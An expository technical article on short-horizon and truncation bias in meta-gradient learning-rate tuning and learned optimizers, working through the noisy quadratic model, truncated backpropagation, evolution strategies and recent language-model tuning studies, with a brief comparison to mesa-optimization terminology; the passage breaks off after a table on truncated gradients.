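# Short-horizon and truncation bias in learned optimizers and meta-gradient learning

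## Inner training, outer training and the horizon

Meta-optimization uses one optimization procedure to tune another. Ordinary training changes a neural network's weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. Before training, engineers choose how large those steps should be and how the slope of the loss should translate into a weight change, mostly by convention and trial. In meta-optimization, a second search makes these choices. It carries out training runs, scores the results and changes the settings so that later runs score better. The settings may be a single number, such as a learning rate, or the thousand or so parameters of a small learned optimizer, a neural network that computes the weight updates.

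Practical training runs often have tens of thousands of steps, and outer training needs a great many runs. It therefore usually uses short runs or short pieces of long ones, but settings that look best over 100 steps can be poor over 10,000.

### One learning rate, ten thousand steps

Take a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits, and suppose that it will train for exactly 10,000 steps. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, studied nearly this case, tuning the learning rate of Adam, a standard hand-designed optimizer. Plain gradient descent is simpler to write down. Let $w_t$ be the weights after $t$ steps, $\ell$ the training loss and $\theta$ the learning rate. Each step moves the weights against the slope:

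$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \theta\,\nabla \ell(w_t).$$

Ten thousand repetitions of this step make up the inner loop. The outer loop is the search over $\theta$. It needs a score for each value of $\theta$, the meta-objective, and a natural choice is the loss of the finished network on held-out data. With $T = 10{,}000$ for the intended run length and $u$ for whatever update rule is in use, the whole problem reads

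$$\theta^*_T = \arg\min_\theta L_T(\theta), \qquad L_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{val}}(w_T(\theta))\big],$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad w_{t+1} = u(w_t;\theta), \quad t = 0,\dots,T-1.$$

The expectation averages over random starting weights and the random order of the data. This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimization is nested in another. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons* (Micaelli and Storkey, 2020) sets it up in much the same way, apart from the expectation. A more common textbook version, also given in the university lecture *Bilevel Optimization and Generalization* (Grosse, 2022), replaces the training run with its end point, defining the inner weights as those that minimize the inner loss. That version is not useful for choosing a learning rate, because if the inner loss has a single minimum and training always reaches it, every workable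 $\theta$ gives the same network. The learning rate matters because training stops before it reaches the minimum, so $T$ is part of the problem itself.

The meta-objective can be the final loss or, as in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), the sum of the losses at every step, which also rewards quick early progress. These two objectives can favour different rules even when the run length is right. Both can be written in the same notation because the final loss is the initial loss plus the change in loss at each step.

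To improve $\theta$ by gradient descent, the outer loop needs the meta-gradient, the derivative of the meta-objective with respect to $\theta$. Carrying out a stretch of inner steps as one computation, so that a program can differentiate through it, is an unroll. For the learning rate the derivative follows from a short recursion. Write $z_t = dw_t/d\theta$ for the sensitivity of the weights to the learning rate. Then $z_0 = 0$ and

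$$z_{t+1} = \big(I - \theta\,\nabla^2 \ell(w_t)\big)\,z_t - \nabla \ell(w_t), \qquad \frac{dL_T}{d\theta} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}(w_T)\cdot z_T\big].$$

The last term of the recursion is the direct effect of $\theta$ on the current step. The term before it carries forward the effect of $\theta$ on all earlier steps, multiplied by a matrix that depends on the curvature of the loss. Over a long run, thousands of these matrices are multiplied together, and the product can explode.

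### What a full run costs

Each update of $\theta$ uses one meta-gradient, and computing that meta-gradient exactly requires a complete inner run. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, used 5,000 outer steps to fit a learning-rate schedule with two free parameters. If each outer step required a full run of 10,000 inner steps, fitting the schedule would take 50 million inner steps to prepare for a run of 10,000. Learned optimizers need more outer steps. Huang and colleagues use 100,000, which would require a billion inner steps per task with full runs of the same length.

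*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the meta-training of VeLO, an earlier learned optimizer, at 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is a Google chip for machine learning). Meta-training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours. Part of the reduction came from updating every 50 steps rather than once per unroll, as VeLO's outer loop did. But Celo2 also learned from far smaller tasks, so the two figures do not isolate the compute needed for long unrolls.

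Memory is the other obstacle. Backpropagation works from the last step to the first and needs the intermediate states, so its storage grows in proportion to the length of the unroll. Micaelli and Storkey estimated that for large networks about 10 steps fitted on the GPUs of the time, whereas training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, takes about 10,000. Computing $z_t$ forwards alongside the weights, as in the recursion above, avoids this storage but requires one extra vector the size of $w$ for every outer parameter. This is trivial for a learning rate, but a learned optimizer with a thousand parameters needs a thousand such vectors. Micaelli and Storkey used this method to differentiate through about 10,000 steps, keeping the number of outer parameters small by sharing each one over a long window of steps.

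Differentiating through a full training run now takes less memory than it did. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, note that naive differentiation through even a digit-classification run would store terabytes. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and regenerates the others by rerunning training from the nearest saved point, with all randomness fixed. It stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and needs $1 + \log_k T$ training runs, where the user picks $k$. For $T = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, that is around 40 states and five runs, and the meta-gradient is exact. But five runs per outer update adds to the computation, which is manageable for a modest number of updates but not for 100,000. The exact gradients were also often infinite on standard training routines, so Engstrom and colleagues had to redesign the routines before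 they could use the gradients for descent. Full-run meta-gradients are now possible at scale, but most work on learned optimizers still truncates the horizon somewhere.

### Three ways to cut the horizon

The simplest way to reduce computation is to end each inner run after $H$ steps, say 100, and have the outer loop minimize $L_H(\theta)$ in place of $L_T(\theta)$. The two functions generally have different minimizers, $\theta^*_H$ and $\theta^*_T$, and short-horizon bias is the difference between them. To isolate this bias, Wu and colleagues computed exact meta-gradients and gave the outer loop enough steps to minimize its objective well, so any harm had to come from the shortened horizon. They compared horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps and found that the short ones led to learning rates that decay far too fast.

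Another way to save computing resources is truncated backpropagation, which keeps the inner run at full length and shortens only the path of the gradient. The program divides the 10,000 steps into segments of $K$ steps, say 50, and computes a meta-gradient for each segment while treating the weights at its start as constants. Every step still counts towards the score, and one inner run yields 200 outer updates instead of one. However, the meta-gradients omit any effect that one segment has on later ones.

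A bookkeeping device from Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, shows how much that is. Let the meta-objective be the sum of the step losses $\ell_t$, and pretend that each step $s$ has its own copy $\theta_s$ of the learning rate. The full meta-gradient adds up the influence of every copy on every later loss:

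$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{s \le t} \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \theta_s}.$$

Truncated backpropagation keeps only the pairs in which $s$ and $t$ fall in the same segment. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $K = 50$, the full sum has about 50 million pairs and the truncated sum has 255,000, or about 0.5%. Truncation drops the other terms whatever their size, though many may be tiny, and the resulting error in the meta-gradient is called truncation bias.

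The horizon is also effectively truncated when a finished learned optimizer runs for longer than any run in its meta-training. With a fixed learning rate, the only problem is still that the value was scored early, since step 9,000 applies the same formula as step 90. A learned optimizer adds a second problem because its updates depend on its inputs. Metz and colleagues' optimizer, for example, receives running averages of past gradients and a representation of the current step number. Late in a long run, such inputs can take values that never occurred in meta-training, so meta-training did not constrain the resulting updates.

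Moudgil and colleagues meta-train Celo2, a recent learned optimizer, by updating it every $K = 50$ inner steps. They draw the length of each inner run between 100 and 2,000 steps on a logarithmic scale, so half of the runs are shorter than about 450 steps. They then use Celo2 to train an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training. It outperformed both VeLO and a tuned Adam, so a long extrapolation can succeed. However, they remove the step size from the learned rule and tune it by hand on the large task, with a conventional decay schedule. The short runs therefore did not determine the step size, which Wu and colleagues found to be the setting most vulnerable to short horizons.

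Papers often use "truncation bias" and "short-horizon bias" as synonyms; Vicol and colleagues write of "truncation, or short horizon, bias". The terms overlap because, within a segment, the truncated meta-gradient is exactly the gradient of a $K$-step problem that begins at the current weights. A method that adjusts the learning rate segment by segment during training therefore solves a series of short problems, which makes the two biases hard to tell apart. Micaelli and Storkey conclude that such greedy methods optimize the wrong objective.

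From here on, "short-horizon bias" and "truncation bias" nevertheless have separate meanings, because the two errors can occur separately and need different fixes. Wu and colleagues had short-horizon bias: their gradients were exact, but the score was taken too early. An outer loop with $H = T$ and $K = 50$ has truncation bias, since it uses the right score but computes the wrong gradient. A better estimator can correct that gradient without lengthening the segments, but it can't fix short-horizon bias, because even an exact gradient of the score at step 100 is not a gradient of the score at step 10,000. Treating the two errors as one can also hide one of them. Grosse remarks that papers sometimes report success with online learning-rate tuning only because they failed to optimize the short-horizon objective properly.

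### Estimating the slope without differentiating

Evolution strategies (ES) avoid backpropagation through the run. The method perturbs $\theta$ at random, carries out a run for each perturbed value, and weights each perturbation by the score that it produced. With $N$ runs and perturbations $\epsilon_i$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, the basic estimator is

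$$\hat g_{\text{ES}} = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon_i\, L(\theta + \epsilon_i).$$

In practice, researchers usually pair each $\epsilon_i$ with its negative and use the difference $L(\theta+\epsilon_i) - L(\theta-\epsilon_i)$, which reduces the noise. In our example, this means raising the learning rate slightly in one run, lowering it in another, and comparing the final losses. The estimator needs no stored history, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the run, and the runs can be done in parallel. On average it gives the gradient of a smoothed meta-objective, $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta+\epsilon)]$. Metz and colleagues wanted the smoothing because small changes in $\theta$ can lead long runs to quite different end points and leave $L_T$ jagged. ES over full runs still needs at least one full run per update, and ES over segments of $K$ steps has truncation bias just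 as backpropagation does. Persistent evolution strategies (PES), the method of Vicol and colleagues that Celo2 uses, carry the perturbations over from one segment to the next to remove this bias.

### Whose objective is short?

When an outer loop selects a rule by a criterion other than the one its designers care about, the problem resembles one in AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define the relevant terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The base objective is the criterion by which a training process selects among possible systems. If the selected system is itself an optimizer, its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses internally to choose among its outputs. The behavioural objective is what the system's behaviour suggests it is optimizing. Outer misspecification here means a gap between the base objective and what the designers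 intended, which Hubinger and colleagues call the outer alignment problem. They also count running a system for a different length of time in testing than in training as a shift between the two conditions. A mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective may appear only under such a shift.

Suppose an outer loop that trains on short runs or short segments produces an update rule that cuts the loss quickly but stalls long before step 10,000. The rule looks myopic, as if it optimized only for the next hundred steps. It may have acquired a short-sighted mesa-objective. Its designers may have wanted $L_T$ but written down $L_H$. Or they may have written down $L_T$ correctly but followed a faulty estimate of its gradient, which is an error in the optimization rather than the objective. It is unclear whether the first explanation can apply at all, because Hubinger and colleagues call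 a system an optimizer only if it searches among options using an explicitly represented objective, and they treat rules produced by deliberate meta-optimization as a separate subject. Which explanation fits the documented failures, and whether one fits them all, depends on how each failure arises.

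## Learning-rate schedules fitted to short runs

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of a short horizon on learning-rate schedules, which are simple to tune and so give the outer loop few ways to fail. They first used a mathematical model in which they could compute any schedule's expected loss without training, then looked for the same behaviour in small neural networks.

### The noisy quadratic model

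Close to a minimum, a network's loss is roughly a bowl that curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. The noisy quadratic model keeps this bowl and adds the noise that comes from computing each gradient on a small random batch of data. Let the coordinates run along the axes of the bowl, with the minimum at zero, and let $h_i$ be the curvature along axis $i$. At each step the optimizer receives the gradient of a bowl with the right shape in slightly the wrong place: its minimum lies at a random point $c_i$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The outer parameters $\theta$ are now a whole sequence of learning rates. With $\alpha$ for the rate at the current step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gives

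$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha h_i (w_i - c_i) = (1-\alpha h_i)\,w_i + \alpha h_i c_i.$$

Let $A_i = \mathbb{E}[w_i^2]$ be the mean squared distance to the optimum along axis $i$. Squaring the update and averaging removes the cross term, since $c_i$ has mean zero and is independent of $w_i$. What remains is

$$A_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha h_i)^2 A_i + (\alpha h_i \sigma_i)^2.$$

The first term shrinks the existing error, and the second adds error from the noise. The expected loss above its minimum, or excess loss, is $\tfrac12\sum_i h_i A_i$, so the curvatures, noise levels and starting distances determine the expected outcome of any schedule. Wu and colleagues have to assume that the noise and the curvature share the same axes, which they call a nontrivial assumption.

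A greedy schedule picks each $\alpha$ to minimize the excess loss after one more step, which is a horizon of $H = 1$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\sum_i h_i^2(1-\alpha h_i)A_i + \alpha\sum_i h_i^3\sigma_i^2 = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha_{\text{greedy}} = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3\,(A_i+\sigma_i^2)}.$$

Schaul, Zhang and LeCun derived the greedy rate for SGD in 2013. Wu and colleagues extended it to SGD with momentum, in which each update also carries over part of the previous one.

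### Two directions and 250 steps

This example uses a bowl with two directions and a run of 250 steps. The steep direction has $h = 1$ and starts at $A = 10$, while the shallow one has $h = 0.01$ and starts at $A = 100$. Both have $\sigma^2 = 1$.

The greedy rate begins at 0.91 and removes most of the steep error in one step. It then drops to 0.10 by step 10, 0.03 by step 50 and 0.017 by the end. For comparison, consider a plateau schedule that holds the rate at 0.5 for 200 steps and then lowers it through 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on down to 1/53. The recursion gives these excess losses:

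| After step | Greedy, steep | Greedy, shallow | Greedy, total | Plateau, steep | Plateau, shallow | Plateau, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.000 | 0.500 | 5.500 | 5.000 | 0.500 | 5.500 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.472 | 0.522 | 0.167 | 0.452 | 0.619 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 0.454 | 0.465 | 0.167 | 0.303 | 0.470 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.427 | 0.431 | 0.167 | 0.067 | 0.234 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.419 | 0.424 | 0.009 | 0.064 | 0.073 |

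The greedy schedule has the lower total loss for about the first 50 steps, so an outer loop that scored both schedules at step 50 would select it. By step 250, its loss is almost six times that of the plateau schedule.

Progress in the shallow direction depends almost entirely on the sum of the learning rates, because $A$ shrinks there by a factor of about $e^{-2h\sum\alpha}$. The plateau schedule's rates add up to about 103 and the greedy schedule's to less than 9. The plateau schedule's large rates cause noise in the steep direction, where the excess loss stays at 0.167 because each step adds as much error as it removes. The last 50 steps remove nearly all of this noise. No schedule of small rates can make up the lost progress in the shallow direction that quickly.

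The greedy formula also gives the shallow direction very little weight because it multiplies each $A$ by $h^2$. At step 250, the shallow $A$ is almost 10,000 times the steep one, yet the two directions contribute about equally to the numerator.

### Why noise and uneven curvature are both needed

In a single direction, the greedy rate is $A/\big(h(A+\sigma^2)\big)$. Substituting it into the recursion gives a new distance of $A\sigma^2/(A+\sigma^2)$, or equivalently

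$$\frac{1}{A_t} = \frac{1}{A_0} + \frac{t}{\sigma^2}.$$

The rate therefore falls roughly as $1/t$, and here this fast decay is exactly right. Grosse explains why: the single number $A$ describes the whole state, and a smaller $A$ now always allows a smaller $A$ later. Nothing is gained by accepting a higher loss at an intermediate step, so the greedy schedule is optimal for every $T$. The same holds in many dimensions if the curvature and noise are equal in all of them. (The final phase of the plateau schedule is this one-dimensional rule applied to the steep direction alone.)

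When the curvatures differ, a single number no longer describes the state. After 10 steps, the plateau schedule has a higher total loss but a lower error in the shallow direction, which matters more over the next 240 steps. The two directions must also share one learning rate. For the shallow direction alone, the greedy rate would start at about 99, which would make the steep direction diverge.

With the same uneven curvature but no noise to suppress, the greedy rule isn't biased towards small learning rates. It starts with a rate of 1.001, which nearly eliminates the steep error, and then jumps to 91 to reduce the shallow one. These two steps cut the excess loss from 5.5 to 0.044. Without momentum, the greedy rates are slightly suboptimal, since rates of 1 and then 100 would remove both errors entirely. The optimality result for noise-free quadratics requires choosing both the learning rate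 and the momentum greedily. That combination is equivalent to conjugate gradient, a classical method that reaches the lowest loss any gradient-based optimizer can attain at each step.

Noise thus creates the immediate reward for lowering the rate, and uneven curvature, or ill-conditioning, creates the delayed cost.

Wu and colleagues tested the argument on a 1,000-dimensional quadratic with curvatures that make conjugate gradient converge as slowly as possible. They fitted a full schedule of learning rates and momenta to minimize the loss at step 250. This schedule reached a final expected loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed rate and momentum they found and 63.86 for the step-by-step greedy schedule. The optimized schedule barely reduced the loss in the steepest directions at first, and it started lowering the learning rate only after about 50 steps. Without noise, the greedy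 and optimized schedules coincided, and both were nearly flat.

Wu and colleagues had to cap the learning rates in the optimized schedule so that the loss could not exceed its starting value in any direction. Without the cap, the search produced schedules that let the loss grow enormously before bringing it down. Such schedules would be unstable on a real network.

### Schedules fitted offline to MNIST

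Real networks are not quadratic, so Wu and colleagues next fitted schedules to a network with two layers of 100 units, trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The schedule had the form

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1+t/5000)^{\beta}},$$

and the outer loop tuned the initial rate $\alpha_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$, with momentum fixed at 0.9. It used a version of stochastic meta-descent (SMD), a method that Schraudolph introduced in 1999. SMD carries the derivative of the weights with respect to the learning rate forward through training, as in the recursion for $z_t$ above, and uses it to adjust the rate by gradient descent. Schraudolph's version gave every weight its own rate and needed approximations to stay affordable. Wu and colleagues tuned only global settings, so they could afford exact derivatives, and they computed each one on a separate training run that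 started from the same weights.

They repeated the fit with horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best decay exponent differed by a factor of more than 100 between the shortest and longest horizons, and short horizons gave much faster decay. They then trained the network for 20,000 steps with each schedule. The final training loss was more than 1,000 times higher with the schedule fitted to 100 steps than with the one fitted to 20,000. Differences in classification error were smaller, though the 100-step schedule left the network severely undertrained and the 1,000-step schedule gave noticeably worse test error than those fitted to longer horizons. Early in training the ranking was reversed, as in the table above.

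These failures come from the objective, because the outer loop optimized it well. At horizons up to 5,000 steps, searches from several random starting points all appeared to reach the global optimum. The gradient search had difficulty at 20,000 steps, and Wu and colleagues left those trajectories out. However, they picked the schedules for the final comparison from maps of the meta-objective, built from 2,500 random samples, so the result does not depend on the gradient search.

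A weaker outer loop could have hidden the problem. Wu and colleagues found in early experiments that poor outer-loop optimization left the settings stuck at values that happened to work well. They warn against relying on this, because any improvement to the outer loop would then make the inner training worse. Vicol and colleagues later used the same MNIST schedule to test persistent evolution strategies.

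Few-shot learning is an exception because a model adapts to a new task in a handful of steps. The scored run is as long as the intended one ($H = T$), so by definition there is no short-horizon bias.

### Tuning the rate during training

An outer loop can also adjust the learning rate while the network trains, which removes the need for separate trial runs. Wu and colleagues tried this on MNIST and, with a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. After every 10 training steps, the outer loop took 100 optimization steps on the learning rate and momentum, using a 5-step lookahead from the current weights. This requires far too much computation for practical use, but it ensured that the outer loop minimized the 5-step loss. Tuning stopped after 25,000 steps, and training continued for another 25,000 with an exponentially decaying rate.

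The outer loop quickly reduced the learning rate to very small values from widely different starting values, and training became very slow. A hand-tuned fixed rate did much better. Each lookahead is a complete 5-step problem with exact gradients, so this is again short-horizon bias, not truncation bias.

Noise makes small rates attractive, so Wu and colleagues tried removing it from the lookahead by using a single batch for all 5 steps. The outer loop then chose very large rates, and training became unstable. The two-direction example shows how this can happen. Without noise in the lookahead, the greedy rate jumps to 91, but training itself is still noisy. The next real batch would put error back into the steep direction, and a step at that rate would multiply that error by 8,100.

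Most practical methods are cheaper and look only one step ahead. *Hypergradient descent* usually means this one-step case. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha g_{t-1}$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell(w_t)}{\partial \alpha} = -\,g_t\cdot g_{t-1},$$

a derivation that *Online Architecture Search for Compressed Sensing based on Hypergradient Descent* (2026) sets out before applying the method to another problem. The learning rate rises when successive gradients point the same way and falls when they oppose each other. The only extra storage is the previous gradient.

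The noisy quadratic model predicts where this rule leads. With a fresh batch at each step, the expected inner product is

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t\cdot g_{t-1}] = \sum_i h_i^2A_i - \alpha\sum_i h_i^3(A_i+\sigma_i^2),$$

which is zero exactly at $\alpha_{\text{greedy}}$. On average, hypergradient descent therefore moves the learning rate towards the greedy value. How close it gets depends on its own step size.

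That dependence helps explain why the method can look better in practice than in theory. According to Micaelli and Storkey, competitive results from greedy tuning often relied on a very low outer learning rate and hand-tuned initial values, so the learning rate being tuned never had time to collapse. When they optimized the learning rate, momentum and weight decay over a full 50-epoch CIFAR-10 run, their settings clearly outperformed those from hypergradient descent.

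*Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2025) gives the first rigorous convergence theory for the method, along with a practical variant. However, convergence does not rule out short-horizon bias. The greedy schedule in the two-direction example also converges, but after step 250 it would need roughly 3,000 more steps to halve the remaining error in the shallow direction.

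Recent experiments with language models have been more encouraging, but their designs limit how far the learning rate can fall. *Dynamic Learning Rate Scheduling based on Loss Changes Leads to Faster Convergence* (2025) describes GreedyLR, which adjusts the rate using recent losses instead of a hypergradient. GreedyLR reached a loss of 2.16 when pretraining a language model with about a billion parameters, compared with 2.28 for the comparison run, and the gap widened throughout training. But the run lasted only 1,000 steps, and GreedyLR could not lower the rate below about 9% of its initial value.

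*SOLAR* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a learning-rate controller by reinforcement learning during the same pretraining run that it controls. The controller's reward combines the latest change in loss with a longer trend and a measure of stability. A conventional schedule supplies the warmup and decay, and the controller multiplies the scheduled rate by a bounded correction that resets at each step. On a model with 130 million parameters, a controller that repeatedly adjusted its own previous rate ended at a perplexity of 27.09 (lower is better). Tying it to the base schedule and bounding its corrections reduced this to 23.74, and using separate corrections for each group of parameters reduced it to 22.87. On a billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 16.52 with a tuned cosine schedule to 14.83 with SOLAR.

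Online tuning can therefore work at this scale. However, SOLAR's controller doesn't set the long-run shape of the schedule, which is the part that went wrong with short horizons in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The 130-million-parameter comparison uses two random seeds and introduces the base schedule and the bounds together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from avoiding short-horizon bias and how much from preventing ordinary instability.

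### Do larger batches or preconditioning remove the bias?

Short-horizon bias in the model requires both noise and ill-conditioning, so Wu and colleagues suggested removing one or the other. Larger batches or variance-reduction methods would lower the noise, and a good preconditioner, which rescales the gradient to even out the curvature, would reduce the ill-conditioning. They left open whether existing methods could do either well enough.

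Theory also supports longer horizons under noise. *Less is More* (2026) studies the related bilevel problem of choosing how much weight to give different sources of training data. The analysis assumes strongly convex losses and a fixed budget of $N$ updates to the model's parameters. The best horizon between outer updates grows as $\log N$ with exact gradients and as $\sqrt{N\log N}$ with noisy ones. Ignoring constants, for $N = 10{,}000$ these horizons are about 9 and 300 steps.

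*Anytime Pretraining* (2026) tests the effect of noise on language models using a batch size of 4,096, well beyond the size at which larger batches stop being efficient. If decay serves to suppress noise, it should matter less at this batch size. Consistent with this, a constant learning rate combined with weight averaging generally beat cosine decay on runs longer than the usual compute-efficient length. But averaging also suppresses noise, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of batch size. It also didn't include an outer loop tuning on short runs.

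Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024) come closer to a direct test in *Stepping on the Edge*, and their results go against the proposed remedy. They eliminated batch noise by computing every gradient on the full training set, which they limited to subsets of 1,024 to 4,096 examples to keep the computation manageable. One of their tuners, a noise-free version of the greedy rule above, chose the rate that minimizes a quadratic approximation of the loss after the next step. Another searched for any rate that lowered the loss sufficiently. Both worked well on simple linear models, but on deep networks they did worse over the full run than a tuned constant rate, even though the quadratic rule lowered the loss more at each individual step.

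The noisy quadratic model does not capture the cause because it holds the curvature fixed. In a real network, curvature changes during training, and the learning rate affects how it changes. On a fixed quadratic whose largest curvature is $\lambda$, a learning rate $\alpha$ above $2/\lambda$ makes the weights oscillate ever more widely along the direction with that curvature. When a network trains at a constant rate, $\lambda$ typically rises until it reaches about $2/\alpha$. The weights then begin to oscillate, which pushes them towards flatter regions and stops $\lambda$ from rising further. A greedy tuner avoids those oscillations by keeping $\alpha$ just below $2/\lambda$, so $\lambda$ keeps rising and the tuner keeps lowering $\alpha$. In Roulet and colleagues' runs, the learning rate fell by three orders of magnitude.

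They then doubled the greedy rate. According to the quadratic approximation, this is the largest rate at which the loss doesn't rise, so the next step should make no progress. Yet it matched or beat a tuned constant rate and always beat the greedy one. They also tried hypergradient descent, but it only matched the constant rate, and the curvature kept slowly increasing.

Wu and colleagues' conclusion that short-horizon bias requires noise holds for a fixed quadratic but not for deep networks in general. Large batches remove noise as a cause of the bias, but not the feedback between learning rate and curvature. They may even make the effect of that feedback easier to see, since batch noise is known to slow the rise in curvature. Roulet and colleagues found that the greedy rule did better than the doubled rate at some small batch sizes.

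There is less evidence on preconditioning. *Amortized Proximal Optimization* (Bae, Vicol and colleagues, 2022) uses a one-step lookahead to learn either a learning rate or a preconditioner. Its score adds two penalties to the loss, one for changing the network's predictions on other examples and one for moving the weights too far. The learned rates generally beat the best fixed rate and were competitive with hand-tuned decay, and the learned preconditioners were competitive with established second-order methods.

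A one-step score can therefore work if it includes more than the loss. As in the single-batch experiment, Bae and colleagues measure the loss on the batch that produced the gradient, which by itself would favour large steps. The penalties limit the step size, and the resulting schedule depends on how heavily the user weights them. The user makes part of the long-horizon judgement when choosing these penalty weights.

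*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, using language models trained with Muon, an optimizer that preconditions each matrix update by giving its different directions roughly equal size. Two models, with 22 million and 130 million parameters, continued training from an intermediate checkpoint at half, the same or double the learning rate. From that checkpoint, a Muon step at half the rate lowered the loss and a step at double the rate raised it. After the rest of the schedule, including the final decay, the larger rate gave the lower validation loss in both models. The conflict between immediate and final loss thus persisted under this kind of preconditioning, at least with the small batches of 16 and 32 used there.

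### Short trial runs for language models

Short horizons also affect tuning that uses no meta-gradient. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) calls it commonplace to test settings on shorter runs before extending training. The benchmark does this too, since a full search at every training length would have required too much compute. Its 2,900 training runs took about 30,000 GPU hours.

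The resulting error can also go in the opposite direction from the one Wu and colleagues found. *WSqD* (2026) examines the common warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the rate to a peak, holds it there and lowers it at the end. The best peak rate fell as the run grew from 15,000 to 60,000 steps, so a peak tuned on the short run would be too large for the long one. One difference from Wu and colleagues' main result is that every trial run included the final decay, which removes the noise caused by a high rate before the loss is measured. When Wu and colleagues added 50 steps of decay before measuring the loss in their quadratic model, short horizons likewise favoured higher rates than they did without it.

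The best warmup length also depends on the training horizon. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained language models with a range of peak rates and warmup lengths. At high peak rates, a longer warmup often gave a higher loss early in training but a lower one later. This reversal occurred even when both runs were stable and had finished warming up. For a model with 60 million parameters, the best tested combination used 30,000 steps of warmup in a run of 128,000, and anyone choosing by a short trial would have rejected it.

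They explain the effect with a noise-free quadratic. The error along a direction whose curvature is close to $2/\alpha$ shrinks very slowly at the peak rate $\alpha$ but quickly at the lower rates used during warmup. In low-curvature directions, the error shrinks more slowly during warmup than it would at the peak rate. This is consistent with the result that greedy tuning is optimal on noise-free quadratics, because that result assumes the rate and momentum can be chosen freely at each step, whereas here the rate must rise linearly and then stay constant.

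Topollai and Choromanska also show that short runs can be useful if the outer loop models how the best setting changes with run length. They fitted a formula for the loss as a function of warmup length and training length, using measurements up to 32,000 steps, and used it to choose the warmup for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. On average, runs with the chosen warmups ended with a loss 0.0016 above the best tested, compared with 0.0138 for a fixed warmup of 1,000 steps and 0.0126 for a warmup of 10% of the run. The method needs no full-length run to choose the warmup, but it relies on the formula holding beyond the measured range. The formula's five parameters must also be refitted for each combination of model size and peak learning rate.

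## Truncated gradients that point the wrong way

An outer loop can move the learning rate in the wrong direction even when its objective includes the loss at every step of a run. This happens when its gradients are truncated at segment boundaries and the omitted effects on later segments outweigh the effects within each segment.

### Which pairs truncation drops

Recall that the full meta-gradient adds up the effect of each copy $\theta_s$ of the learning rate on every loss $\ell_t$ from that step on. For plain gradient descent, every term has an explicit form. With $g_t = \nabla\ell(w_t)$, and with $\theta_s$ acting in the step that produces $w_s$, it is

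$$M_{st} = \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial \theta_s} = -\,g_t^\top\big(I-\theta\nabla^2\ell(w_{t-1})\big)\cdots\big(I-\theta\nabla^2\ell(w_s)\big)\,g_{s-1}.$$

The factors in each term apply from right to left. A slightly larger learning rate moves the weights a little further along $-g_{s-1}$, each matrix propagates that displacement through one more step, and multiplying by $g_t$ gives the resulting change in loss. When $s=t$, there are no matrices, and the term is the one-step hypergradient from the previous section.

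Vicol and colleagues arrange these terms in a triangular matrix. For a run of four steps cut into segments of $K=2$, it looks like this:

$$\left(\begin{array}{cc|cc} M_{11}&M_{12}&M_{13}&M_{14}\\ &M_{22}&M_{23}&M_{24}\\ \hline &&M_{33}&M_{34}\\ &&&M_{44}\end{array}\right)$$

Truncated backpropagation sums the two triangles on the diagonal and drops the block at the top right. Whether it drops a pair depends on the pair's position as well as its delay. For example, $M_{12}$ and $M_{23}$ both span one step, but truncation keeps $M_{12}$ and drops $M_{23}$.

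If the dropped terms mostly have the same sign as the kept ones, the truncated gradient is too small but still points the right way. This does little harm, because an outer optimizer such as Adam largely ignores the overall scale of a gradient. If the dropped terms have the opposite sign and are larger, the truncated gradient points the wrong way.

The two-direction bowl from the previous section shows such a reversal. Suppose that the learning rate is fixed at 0.3 for all 250 steps and that the score is the sum of the excess losses. The expected derivative of that score, for different segment lengths, is:

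| Segment length $K$ | Steep direction | Shallow direction | Total | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | −1.3 | 29.3 | lowers it |
| 10 | 51.9 | −7.1 | 44.8 | lowers it |
| 50 | 58.4 | −31.4 | 27.0 | lowers it |
| 125 | 59.4 | −71.5 | −12.1 | raises it |
| 250 (exact) | 59.7 | −123.3 | −63.6 | raises it |

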